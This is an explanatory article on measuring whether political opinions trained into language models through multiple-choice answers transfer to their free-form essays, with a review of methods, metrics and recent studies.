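# When opinions trained through multiple-choice answers do not appear in a language model's essays

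## What opinion training changes and what an essay tests

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token, given the text so far. It writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen sets of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the numerical weights that the model uses to compute its probabilities. This can change its answers to questions on which people disagree, such as gun control or whether an employee should defer to a team leader.

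Researchers who study the opinions of language models mostly use questions with fixed options, because such answers are easy to count. Users mostly ask for something else: an explanation, advice, a draft, an essay. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, left it open whether the opinions they had measured through multiple choice would appear in dialogue or in open-ended answers. The doubt is sharper when someone has used such questions to train an opinion in, since the training itself may have touched little beyond the picking of options. (The word "opinion" is shorthand here. Santurkar and colleagues do not regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people who shaped them.)

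### One proposition, two requests

A survey item might present the proposition "The death penalty should be legal for people convicted of murder" and ask the model to reply with one letter, (A) for Agree or (B) for Disagree. A question that the model must answer by picking one of the listed options is called a forced-choice item. A response's stance is the side it takes (for, against or neutral). If a developer fine-tunes the model to answer A to this item, the trained stance is "for".

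The developer then removes the options and asks the model to "write an essay on whether the death penalty should be legal for people convicted of murder." The model responds in free-form text, a category that also includes arguments and short open answers. The request must leave the side open to show which side the model takes by default. A model with no lean at all could comply with "Write an essay defending the death penalty," so that request would test only whether the model follows an instruction.

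An essay also gives the model more freedom than a multiple-choice item. The model can argue for the proposition, argue against it, present both cases without taking a side, or turn to the history of capital punishment. Studies often ask for less than an essay. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, asked a model "What are your thoughts on the death penalty?" Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, asked for a view "in a few sentences". These short answers are free-form text, but they do not show whether the model would maintain a stance over several pages.

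Many of the fixed-option questions in this field come from OpinionQA, a dataset Santurkar and colleagues built from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It holds 1,498 questions, with answers from the US public as a whole and from 60 demographic groups. To measure a model's opinion on a question, they took the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, excluded the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Later papers give different question counts. Jo gives 1,506, and *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives about 500, probably meaning the subset of 500 highly contentious questions on which the original paper tried to steer models toward the views of particular groups.

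### Letters, sentences and numbers

In the death-penalty item, the model is trained to produce a single letter. "A" means "for" only because the prompt lists the options in that order. Jo trains models on letters, as do Suh and colleagues.

In a second format, the model has to reproduce a whole option exactly. The prompt might list "I would keep the death penalty for murder" and "I would abolish the death penalty for murder", and the model answers with one of those sentences. Dierking and colleagues trained this way and then tested with letters and with free answers, so even their multiple-choice test differed somewhat from the training format. The model is still copying text from the prompt, but a sentence states a position and looks more like prose than a letter does.

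Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used a rating scale in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They showed models statements that express a value, such as achievement or security, and asked how far each statement motivates the model's actions, from 1 (hardly ever) to 6 (consistently). The models had to reply with only an integer. In the running example, the statement might be "Murderers deserve to die" and the target answer 6.

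### How the training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a supplied target answer. For a prompt x and a target answer y, the training minimizes the loss

L = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.30, the loss is about 1.20; at 0.95 it is about 0.05. After each example, or each small batch, the training procedure nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For a target of several tokens the loss is a sum with one term per token, each conditional on the tokens before it:

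L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A letter answer therefore adds one term to the loss per item, and a sentence adds perhaps a dozen. An essay would add hundreds, but opinion training on forced-choice items includes no essays. For most of their SFT runs, Dierking and colleagues used a variant that first rescales the probabilities of the two option sentences to sum to one. The loss then depends only on the relative probability of the two sentences and does not directly raise or lower the probability of any other text.

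Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. In the running example, the "keep" sentence would be preferred and the "abolish" sentence rejected.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes a detour through a second model, the reward model, which learns from people's preferences to give answers a score r. Training then maximizes

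E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀; KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and a larger β weakens the penalty. In ordinary use the model writes whole answers and the reward model scores them, but Dierking and colleagues restricted the calculation to the two listed options, so in that experiment RLHF did not reward any prose that the model had composed.

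### Training toward a side, and training toward a split

The methods above determine how the model moves toward a target. The choice of target is separate, and it determines what we can expect from the essay.

In one-sided training, the target answer to every item is on the same side of a dispute. Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions, each with two options that express opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained one copy of a model toward each end. Nie and colleagues chose one value from a larger set, set the target rating of every statement tied to it to 1, and kept the model's original ratings as the targets for all other statements. In both designs the trained stance is clear, so a reader can check whether an essay expresses it.

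Distribution matching has a different aim. It trains the model's answer probabilities to equal the shares of a surveyed group that chose each option. Jo minimizes the cross-entropy

L = −Σᵥ P(v | x) · log Q(v | x),

where v runs over the answer letters, P is the share of people who chose each letter and Q is the model's probability for it. Suh and colleagues minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares to the model's, which differs from this sum only by a constant and so has the same optimum. If P puts everything on one letter, the formula turns back into the SFT loss.

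Suppose that 54 percent of a group agree with the death-penalty proposition and 46 percent disagree. A model that answers A (agree) with probability 0.54 has the lowest possible loss, about 0.69. A model that answers A with probability 0.90 has a loss of about 1.12, and training lowers that probability toward 0.54. The finished model therefore has no single stance to express in an essay. If asked for a hundred essays, it might write 54 in favor and 46 against, or a hundred that weigh both sides, and the loss on the answer letters does not favor either pattern. A balanced essay is therefore not a failure, and it may be the most faithful essay the model could write.

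Other splits do favor one side. One OpinionQA question is what priority the federal government should give to spending more on education. In the example Jo prints, 53.8 percent of respondents called it a top priority, 34.0 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent called it a lower priority, and 3.9 percent said it should not be done. Because almost 88 percent chose one of the two most favorable answers, an essay against more spending would be odd from a model trained on that item.

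Suh and colleagues put a description of a group into the prompt, such as people who live in the southern United States, so their model learns a different distribution of answers for each group. An essay request that names no group therefore asks for something the training did not specify. Suh and colleagues also point out that some earlier work with survey data trains on only the most common answer instead of the whole distribution. For the group split 54 to 46, this makes "agree" the only correct answer, so the model is trained toward one side even though the group was divided.

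### What counts as a failure to transfer

With one-sided training it makes sense to ask whether the essay has followed. People who report that it has not may mean any of three outcomes:

- **Unchanged:** the essay takes the same stance, to the same degree, as the essay the model wrote before training.
- **Neutral:** the essay ends on neither side, because it gives both real weight or because it avoids the dispute.
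- **Contrary:** the essay argues against the trained stance.

These labels can overlap because "unchanged" is a comparison of two essays, while "neutral" and "contrary" describe one essay after training. The combinations for the model trained to take the stance "for" are as follows.

| Essay before training | Essay after training | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Against | Against, equally strongly | Unchanged and contrary: the training did not reach the essay |
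| Neutral | Neutral | Unchanged and neutral: again no effect on the essay |
| Against | Neutral | The essay moved toward the trained stance but stopped short of it |
| For | For, equally strongly | Unchanged, and in agreement from the start |
| For | Neutral or against | The essay moved away from the trained stance |

The fourth row is easy to misread because, if the model already wrote in favor of the death penalty, an unchanged essay agrees with the trained stance but is little evidence of whether training can change essays. This can happen because models rarely start out neutral. On a set of political survey questions, Dierking and colleagues found that the untrained model already picked the liberal group's side 82 percent of the time. That figure measures choices, not essays, but if the model's essays leaned the same way, that would hide part of the effect of training toward the liberal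 side. Santurkar and colleagues mention that Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, answered that the death penalty should not exist. To test transfer in a model like that, "for" would be a much better trained stance than "against".

Developers often train chat models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. A neutral essay may result from that earlier training, so it does not prove that the opinion training had no effect.

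A change in the essay can also mislead, because fine-tuning on thousands of one-token answers might alter how a model writes regardless of the opinion those answers expressed. To control for this, Nie and colleagues trained another copy, the control-tuned model, on the same prompts in the same format but with its original ratings unchanged. Differences between the two copies then come mainly from the altered ratings.

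### Why the essay might stay put, and why it might move

There is a good argument that multiple-choice training should hardly change a model's essays. The loss on a lettered item depends on the model's probabilities at one position, directly after a list of options and a request for a letter. An essay begins in a different context and with a different kind of token. The model could meet every training target by learning a narrow rule such as "where options are listed, pick the harsher one", which would not apply to an essay prompt without options. Jo similarly reasons that training on letters alone "should not break or change freeform responses drastically".

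Training on multiple-choice answers could instead be expected to change a model's essays, because the same weights produce both. To pick the right option on a new question, the model has to work out which option expresses which side. Dierking and colleagues showed each training question in both display orders, so always picking the first option would have been wrong half the time. If the model relies on the same internal lean toward one side when it chooses and when it writes, shifting that lean may be the easiest way for training to lower the loss, and the essays would shift too. Dierking and colleagues take a similar view, placing the effects of training "at the level of the underlying value itself".

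A model could do well on new multiple-choice questions by learning either the narrow rule or the shared lean, so good results don't show which one it learned. The two expectations also come from different kinds of training. Jo trained on single letters to match distributions, which gives the model little to copy in an essay and often no clear side to move toward, whereas Dierking and colleagues used full sentences to train toward one side. Each expectation could be right for the kind of training it came from. A cleaner test would be to train a model toward one side using single letters, then ask it for an essay without specifying which side to take.

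## How the gap between choices and essays is measured

A test of the gap gives the model the same propositions as multiple-choice questions and as essay prompts, both before and after the opinion training. Each step involves a decision that can change the size of the gap.

### From held-out propositions to two shifts

The researcher first sets aside propositions that will not appear in training. Otherwise, a model could score well by memorizing that the answer to the death-penalty question is A. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) also drew their test items from a different source than their training data. They used DPO to train two small models to agree or disagree with sentences from party manifestos, then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties.

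The model then answers each proposition twice, once in each display order, so that a habit of picking the first option averages out to 50 percent. Swapping the options does not correct for a habit of agreeing with everything. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models how far they agreed with statements from opposing sides of political disputes. Among the seven models with public weights, mean agreement was positive for both sides' statements in about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country. The propositions should therefore be worded so that "agree" is the trained answer to only about half of them.

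Next, the researcher removes the options and requests free-form text on each proposition. A stance judge, which may be a person or another language model, rates which side each text takes. The judge should not know which texts come from the trained model. Finally, the researcher subtracts the scores from before training. Let C be the share of held-out propositions on which the model picks the trained stance, averaged over both option orders, and T the share on which its text takes that stance. With 0 for before training and 1 for after,

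choice shift = C₁ − C₀

text shift = T₁ − T₀

transfer ratio = (T₁ − T₀) / (C₁ − C₀).

If the choices have moved toward the trained stance, a ratio of 1 means that the text moved just as far toward it, 0 means that the text did not move, and a negative ratio means that the text moved away from it.

The subtraction is needed because choices and text can disagree even in a model without opinion training. Looking only at the text written after training can also mislead. When Weeber and colleagues asked their models for opinionated summaries, nearly all the models still leaned left, including those trained toward the right. But the right-trained models leaned left less than the untrained ones on nearly every issue, so their text had shifted even though most of the summaries still leaned left.

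### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher tests a model on 100 held-out propositions. The model picks the trained stance on 40 of them before training and 95 afterwards. It writes 20 essays that argue for the trained stance before training and 35 afterwards. The choice shift is 55 points, the text shift is 15 points, and the transfer ratio is 15/55, or about 0.27.

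However, choices could rise by at most 60 points and essays by at most 80. Choices rose by 55 points, which is 0.92 of the possible increase (55/60), and essays rose by 15, which is 0.19 (15/80). The ratio of the essay share to the choice share is 0.20.

Both calculations leave out changes among the other essays. Suppose 30 were neutral and 50 contrary before training, and 55 were neutral and 10 contrary afterwards. Many essays stopped opposing the trained stance but did not start supporting it. If each trained-side response scores +1, each neutral one 0 and each contrary one −1, the average essay score rose from −0.30 to +0.25, while the average choice score rose from −0.20 to +0.90.

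| Scale | Choice shift | Text shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points on the trained side | 55 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Share of the available room | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Average rating from −1 to +1 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The same responses therefore support both "about a quarter carried over" and "half carried over". The count is better for estimating how often the model will argue for the trained side, while the average rating is better for detecting any influence on the writing. Dierking and colleagues used the second type of measure, rating free answers on a seven-point scale.

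The starting point can matter even more. If choices had risen from 80 to 95 while essays again rose from 20 to 35, both shifts would be 15 points and the ratio would be 1, which looks like complete transfer. As fractions of the distance to 100, the shifts would be 0.75 and 0.19. The ratio is also unstable when choices barely move. A choice shift of 2 points and an essay shift of 3 give a ratio of 1.5, which probably means nothing. A study should report the starting and final shares for both choices and essays, as well as the ratio.

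### Why totals are not enough

The totals give only a range for the number of propositions on which the model contradicts itself by picking the trained stance and then writing an essay against it. After training, the invented model picks the trained stance on 95 propositions and writes 10 essays against that stance. At most 5 of those essays can be on the 5 propositions where it chose the other side, so it contradicts itself on between 5 and 10 propositions. Before training, it picked the same stance on 40 propositions and wrote 50 essays against it, so there could have been anywhere from 0 to 40 contradictions. Training might therefore have added as many as 10 contradictions or removed as many as 35.

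To measure the gap on each proposition, the researcher must keep its choice and essay together, before and after training. These paired records also show how many answers changed sides in each direction, which a net change doesn't show. With 100 propositions, a 15-point shift in the essays could mean that 15 essays joined the trained side and none left it, or that 35 joined and 20 left. The 95 percent confidence interval for the shift would run from about 8 to 22 points in the first case and from about 1 to 29 in the second.

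One essay per proposition may not be enough, since a model can write different essays from the same prompt. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each writing prompt five times. For one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, 17.4 percent of the prompts with a political premise produced texts on both sides of neutral. Some apparent contradictions between a choice and an essay will therefore be due to chance.

### What the writing request leaves open

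A request such as "Argue that the death penalty is right" cannot reveal the model's stance, but an open request such as "Write a paragraph about the death penalty" lets the model take no side or decline.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, provide evidence of how much prompt wording matters. They tested whether models treat matched left- and right-coded topics alike, using 50 pairs such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Five prompt templates asked for the case that each topic was good, bad, right or wrong. Every template dictated the verdict, including the one that asked for a paragraph ("Write a paragraph describing how good X is"), so the results don't measure the models' stance. A judge model rated each reply as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The table gives the average rating as a percentage for four of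 the templates.

| Model | "Argue that X is good" | "Tell me evidence that supports that X is good" | "Write a paragraph describing how good X is" | "Tell me how good X is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 65.8 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0 | 96.0 | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 89.4 | 73.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, before consistency training | 57.2 | 69.1 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
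| Qwen3-14B, after consistency training | 96.1 | 95.9 | 92.0 | 95.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7's score falls by about 50 points between "Argue that" and "Tell me how", although the topics and the requested verdicts are the same. The last two rows are more relevant to before-and-after comparisons. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to treat opposing topics evenly and helpfully, which raised its score by 39 points on the "argue" template and 62 on "tell me how". A text shift measured with a single template could depend just as heavily on the template, so a researcher should use several wordings and keep each one identical before and after training.

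Instructions placed before the conversation must also stay fixed. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published instructions on political even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent with no change to the model's weights.

Part of their training did use an open request, "Tell me about" followed by a topic. The reward was highest for a reply midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference text. They argue that this reward alone would have taught the model to hedge, refuse or present both sides, so they multiplied it by a separate helpfulness score. An essay test with an open request has the same weakness, because a cautious reply looks neutral whatever the model's lean. Models can add balance even when the user asks for one side. On a separate set of paired political requests, GPT-5.5 volunteered hedges or counterarguments 37 percent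 of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 42 percent.

Weeber and colleagues found a useful compromise by asking for opinionated summaries of contrasts such as privatization versus public ownership, without telling the model which side to take. This makes the text easier to compare with a forced choice, though it may draw out a side that the model would not volunteer. They limited the summaries to four policy issues with strong training effects, so the results are not an average over all topics.

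An open request has to avoid a built-in premise, because a loaded request could easily hide the effect of training. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared questions such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" with questions built on the other side's assumptions. Among the seven open-weight models, the replies differed in stance by an average of 1.0 to 2.2 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model.

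### Refusals and malformed text

A refusal gives no stance to rate, so it should be counted separately from a neutral essay. A model trained on thousands of single-letter answers might also respond to an essay request with "A", or write text that breaks off or makes no sense. A judge that can choose only "for", "neutral" or "against" will probably rate all of these responses, including refusals, as neutral.

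Suppose that 20 of the 55 "neutral" essays in the invented example were really refusals, and that there were none before training. Excluding the refusals leaves 35 trained-side essays out of 80 usable texts, or 44 percent, and raises the text shift from 15 points to 24. Neither figure is definitive, because the shift would have been 35 points if all 20 missing essays had taken the trained side and 15 if none had. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting the result of only one treatment of refusals.

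Refusals are often related to the opinion under study, so dropping them can bias the result. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models survey questions along with a description of the user. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 percent of the questions when the user was conservative and 16.2 percent when the user was liberal. On the questions it answered for both users, its answers differed by 0.58 points on a five-point scale. Under the most extreme assumptions about the missing answers, the difference could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15. These were multiple-choice answers, but the same calculation works for essays.

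Replies to multiple-choice questions also need sorting. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, separate replies that contain one valid option from replies that contain none or several. The second group made up 3 to 22 percent of the replies in their three hand-labeled sets. Training on fixed options may teach a model to reply in the required format. If unusable replies become rarer, the number of replies that choose the trained side can rise without any change of opinion. Weeber and colleagues checked for this and found that training hardly changed the share of valid replies.

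### Checking the judge against people

A language model can rate thousands of essays, but its ratings need to be checked against human ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three judge models and took the median of their scores. They hid from the judges which model had written each text and under which condition. Three members of the research team then rated 200 of the texts. The median human and judge scores had a correlation of 0.85, and they were on the same side, or both neutral, for 80.5 percent of the texts. Pairs of human raters agreed in this way on an average of 75.9 percent of the texts, so the judges did about as well as could be expected. One rater's scores clustered near the middle of the scale, possibly because that person treated hedged texts as neutral.

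Where a judge draws the line around neutral affects counts, such as the number of "trained-side essays", more than it affects average ratings. Effects calculated from a single judge differed from those calculated from the median of three judges by only 0.09 points on average. But when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues counted how often changing a text's political vocabulary moved it to the opposite side, the rate for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on the judge.

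The choice of judge can also change the apparent size of a training effect. Phan and colleagues had four judge models score how evenly Qwen3-14B wrote about opposing topics. Training improved the score by 41 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge and by 25 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The score improved with all four judges.

Validation on one set of texts may not carry over to another. The 200 texts came from open-weight models and were at most 50 words long. On texts from three closed models, pairs of judges agreed on which side a text took only 40 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 78 percent for the open-weight models. A transfer study should therefore have people rate essays written before and after training, at the length the study uses. If training makes the prose more hedged, the judge may make different errors on the two sets, and subtracting one set's scores from the other's will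 not cancel them.

### The control-tuned model

Training a model on short answers can make it blunter or more evasive regardless of which opinion the answers express, so part of the change in its essays may come from the format. Researchers can estimate that part with a control-tuned model.

In the invented example, suppose the control copy's trained-side essays rise from 20 to 28 and its choices from 40 to 42. The changed opinions then account for only 7 points of the difference in essays (35 − 28) and 53 points of the difference in choices (95 − 42), so the transfer ratio falls from 0.27 to 0.13. The correction can also raise the ratio. If the control copy wrote only 10 trained-side essays and its choices were still 42, the opinions would account for 25 points of the difference in essays, and the ratio would be 0.47.

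Training the control model on its own original answers may strengthen the lean it already had. Another approach, used by Weeber and colleagues, is to train one copy of a model to prefer the left answer and another to prefer the right. The format should affect both copies similarly, so a difference between their texts is good evidence that the opinions carried over. However, that difference combines two shifts that may not be equal. Weeber and colleagues found that training toward the right had a much stronger effect on choices, because the models already leaned left.

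## Choices and essays already disagree before opinion training

Before opinion training, a model may already pick one side of a question in multiple choice and argue for the other in an essay. In an early test of two models, this happened on about a third of the propositions. The more often it happens before training, the less surprising the same mismatch should be afterward.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 one-sentence propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The main comparison used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which newer models have long since replaced, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

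In the multiple-choice half, each model answered every proposition under ten slightly different opening questions, such as one asking for its "opinion" and another for its "view". The prompt also told the model to pick an option "or I will lose my job", which produced valid answers almost every time. In the open half, ten other prompts asked for a blog post, an opinion piece, a podcast statement and so on about the same proposition. These prompts told the model to clearly agree or disagree, so few of the texts were neutral. GPT-4 judged the stance of the texts, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 99 of 100 texts from Mistral and on all 100 from GPT-3.5.

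On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most multiple-choice prompts but disagreed under most writing prompts. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model did the reverse on any proposition.

A change of politics doesn't easily explain this one-way pattern. Röttger and colleagues found that the changes tended to move the models toward the economic right and the libertarian end of the social scale. But the test includes propositions from opposing sides, so a purely political shift should also have changed some answers from disagreement to agreement. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to agree when they saw a list of options and to disagree when they wrote. People labeled 200 texts, 158 as disagreeing with the proposition and only 32 as agreeing.

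The answers were also unstable within each format. Across the ten multiple-choice wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. Across the ten writing prompts, GPT-3.5 did so on 13 and Mistral on 10. These counts include any proposition with at least one answer on each side, whereas the comparison between formats required opposite majorities. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

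Forcing a choice also makes a model take sides it would not otherwise take. When Röttger and colleagues listed the options without requiring a choice, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant did so 75.8 percent of the time. Of 100 invalid replies they read, 63 argued for both sides. If such a model answers "agree" when forced to choose but then writes a balanced essay, the essay may be more typical of it.

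### What a mismatch after training can show

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a model answers 60 propositions before training, and a third of them show the mismatch between choices and essays that Röttger and colleagues found. A researcher then trains one copy of the model to agree with all 60 propositions and another to disagree with all of them. Both trainings succeed completely on the choices but have no effect on the essays.

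| Propositions | Choice before training | Essay before and after | After training to agree | After training to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Agree | Disagree | Choice and essay conflict | Choice and essay match |
| 20 | Disagree | Disagree | Choice and essay conflict | Choice and essay match |
| 20 | Agree | Agree | Choice and essay match | Choice and essay conflict |

In the copy trained to agree, 40 essays contradict the choices, but 20 of those conflicts existed before training. In the copy trained to disagree, 40 essays match the trained stance, which looks like fairly good transfer even though no essay has changed. The transfer ratio is zero for both copies. Comparing essays with choices only after training therefore cannot show whether the training caused a conflict or a match.

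### When the first letter is not the answer

A model can also give conflicting answers within a single reply. Many studies, including that of Santurkar and colleagues, take a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from the probabilities of the option letters as the first token, without having the model write the answer.

The method can record the wrong answer when the model would not have started with a letter. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as the first token, C a probability of 0.04 and A a probability of 0.02. The researcher records C because it is the more probable letter. But if the model is allowed to write, it will usually begin with something like "Sure! Here's my response" and may then choose A.

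In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues to six models, asking each question ten times with the options in different orders. They compared the most probable first letter with the option chosen in the written reply, which a trained classifier identified with about 99 percent accuracy. The two answers differed 66.2 percent of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3 percent for the much larger Llama2-70b-Chat.

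Refusals explain part of the mismatch. Llama2-7b-Chat refused to answer about half of the questions in writing, while its letter probabilities could still favor an opinion. But a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals, and mismatches also occurred on questions that weren't about opinions. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge and reasoning, the same model's first letter differed from its written answer 51.4 percent of the time. It scored 41.0 percent when Wang and colleagues graded the text and 34.9 percent when they graded the letter.

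Asking the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six. Showing them a sample answer was riskier. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the first-letter method recorded C for Llama2-70b-Chat about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent with the instruction to start with a letter.

The main risk in measuring the effect of opinion training is a misleading measurement before training. Training on letters probably teaches a model to begin its reply with one, so the first letter becomes its real answer. If the model used to begin with "Sure" or a refusal, the choice shift compares its real answer after training with a letter it might never have written before. Classifying the full written reply before and after training would avoid this problem. Without that step, a disagreement between the first letter and an essay may have little to do with essays,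 because the model's written choice might also have disagreed with the letter.

### Survey answers and writing in character

A different kind of mismatch appears when a model writes as a persona. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave seven models personas that combined a demographic group with a stance, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. Each model wrote 50 short statements per persona, and GPT-4 judged which of two opposing stances each statement supported. The steerability score was the share of statements that supported the assigned stance.

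For each survey question, Liu and colleagues compared the side the model picked in multiple choice with the side it was easier to steer toward. The two matched 51.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The survey probabilities explained only 1.8 percent of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018).

This result is weaker evidence of a gap than it first appears, because the prompts told the models which side to take. Survey answers did not predict how well a model followed those instructions, but this does not show that its unprompted essays contradicted its choices. Many scores were also close to the maximum. With no demographic group in the persona, GPT-3.5 averaged between 98 and 100 percent on each of the three topic areas. When a model argues both sides almost perfectly, small chance differences can decide which side scores higher, and no survey answer could predict that well.

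### Comparisons from 2026

Newer models still express different opinions in multiple-choice answers than in essays, but studies from 2026 define disagreement so differently that their percentages do not form a trend.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues covered ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, in 23 combinations of topic and country. For each combination they wrote five prompts for each side, in both multiple-choice and open formats. Some pairs of prompts differed only in political vocabulary. In one pair, the first prompt asked about military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second referred to "the Kiev regime" and a "special military operation". Other prompts had opposing premises. The open replies were short paragraphs, not essays.

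For the seven open-weight models, choice scores and text scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of matched cases. The remaining 29.4 percent cannot all be counted as contradictions, because a pair may include a neutral answer. The neutral survey questions were multiple choice only, so every matched prompt contained loaded wording or a loaded premise, and the 70.6 percent does not show how often the two formats agree on neutral prompts. Loaded wording probably raises agreement by pushing answers in both formats toward the same side. The premise prompts could lower it, because the multiple-choice version asked whether a claim was true, while the open version often asked the model to explain the claim.

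The results also show that writing is not always the less stable format. Changing the political vocabulary reversed the side the open-weight models chose in 24.0 percent of pairs, but reversed the side their texts took in only 9.8 percent. The text figure depends heavily on the judge, so the true difference may be smaller. Premises, however, moved text more than choices in eight of the ten models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted stronger framing effects in open text generally but did not find them.

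Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, replaced survey statements with 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians from 23 countries. The model first identified the main position in a post and then gave its own. In five multiple-choice prompts about agreement, support and similar attitudes, it chose from "support", "oppose", "neutral" and "not sure". In two open prompts, it wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to share the post with. Another model, Gemma-3-27B, judged the stance of both texts.

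Osman and colleagues made their detailed comparison on 2,000 posts with one model, Gemma-3-12B. They excluded 540 posts for which the model gave the same answer to fewer than four of the five multiple-choice prompts. In the remaining 1,460, the model's choice matched its reply 59.8 percent of the time and its shared comment 55.4 percent. All three matched in 48.9 percent. They also report 75.8 percent agreement between choices and comments, which contradicts the 55.4 percent and most likely refers to replies and comments. If so, the two kinds of text agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the choice, which suggests a real difference between choosing and writing.

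These figures are low, given that the set already excludes the least stable choices. Still, a mismatch could be as small as "support" in one format and "neutral" in the other, and posts are harder to interpret than survey statements because they often rely on context the model doesn't have.

The best evidence on longer texts comes from the Swedish election of September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) collected 97 policy propositions from Swedish voting advice applications and added 10 of their own. They combined these with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches, letters and social media captions, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively. Six models each received the resulting 24,717 Swedish prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into five levels of support or opposition, plus refusals.

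The table shows how many of the 107 propositions had a dominant type of text under the neutral wording, meaning a type that made up at least half of the responses.

| Model | Exclusively favorable | Mostly favorable | Neutral or ambivalent | No dominant type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
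| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

Bruinsma and colleagues found that GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 propositions, while Grok's mostly gave one-sided support on 50. This shows how much the default essay depends on the model. The study did not include multiple-choice questions, so it does not measure how often a model's texts contradicted its choices. But a multiple-choice question without a neutral option would record a side for GPT even on the 77 propositions where its texts usually took none. After opinion training, balanced essays from GPT or favorable ones from Grok could just be the model's usual way of writing.

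No model wrote mostly unfavorable texts about any proposition, possibly in part because of how the prompts were worded. One example of a "neutral" prompt was a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a favorable answer. On average, the models other than Grok wrote favorably both about introducing a third legal gender and about repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. When the prompt described a proposition as a bad idea, however, between 97.0 and 99.3 percent of the texts argued against it, depending on the model.

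The newer models often supported propositions when given a writing task, whereas the two models Röttger and colleagues tested mostly rejected them when asked for an opinion in prose. A lean toward agreement or disagreement in essays therefore depends on the request as well as the model, and a study cannot correct for it with a figure taken from another set of prompts. The Swedish counts are provisional because Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the judge's labels against human ones.

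### Other explanations for the disagreement

Some mismatches may come from the wording of the questions rather than the format, because studies often change both. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked direct political questions in three paraphrased versions, and five of the models changed stance between versions on some topics. In the Swedish study, Grok's 77 texts on a third legal gender all addressed the same proposition, yet they included 11 exclusively favorable, 25 neutral and 20 exclusively unfavorable texts.

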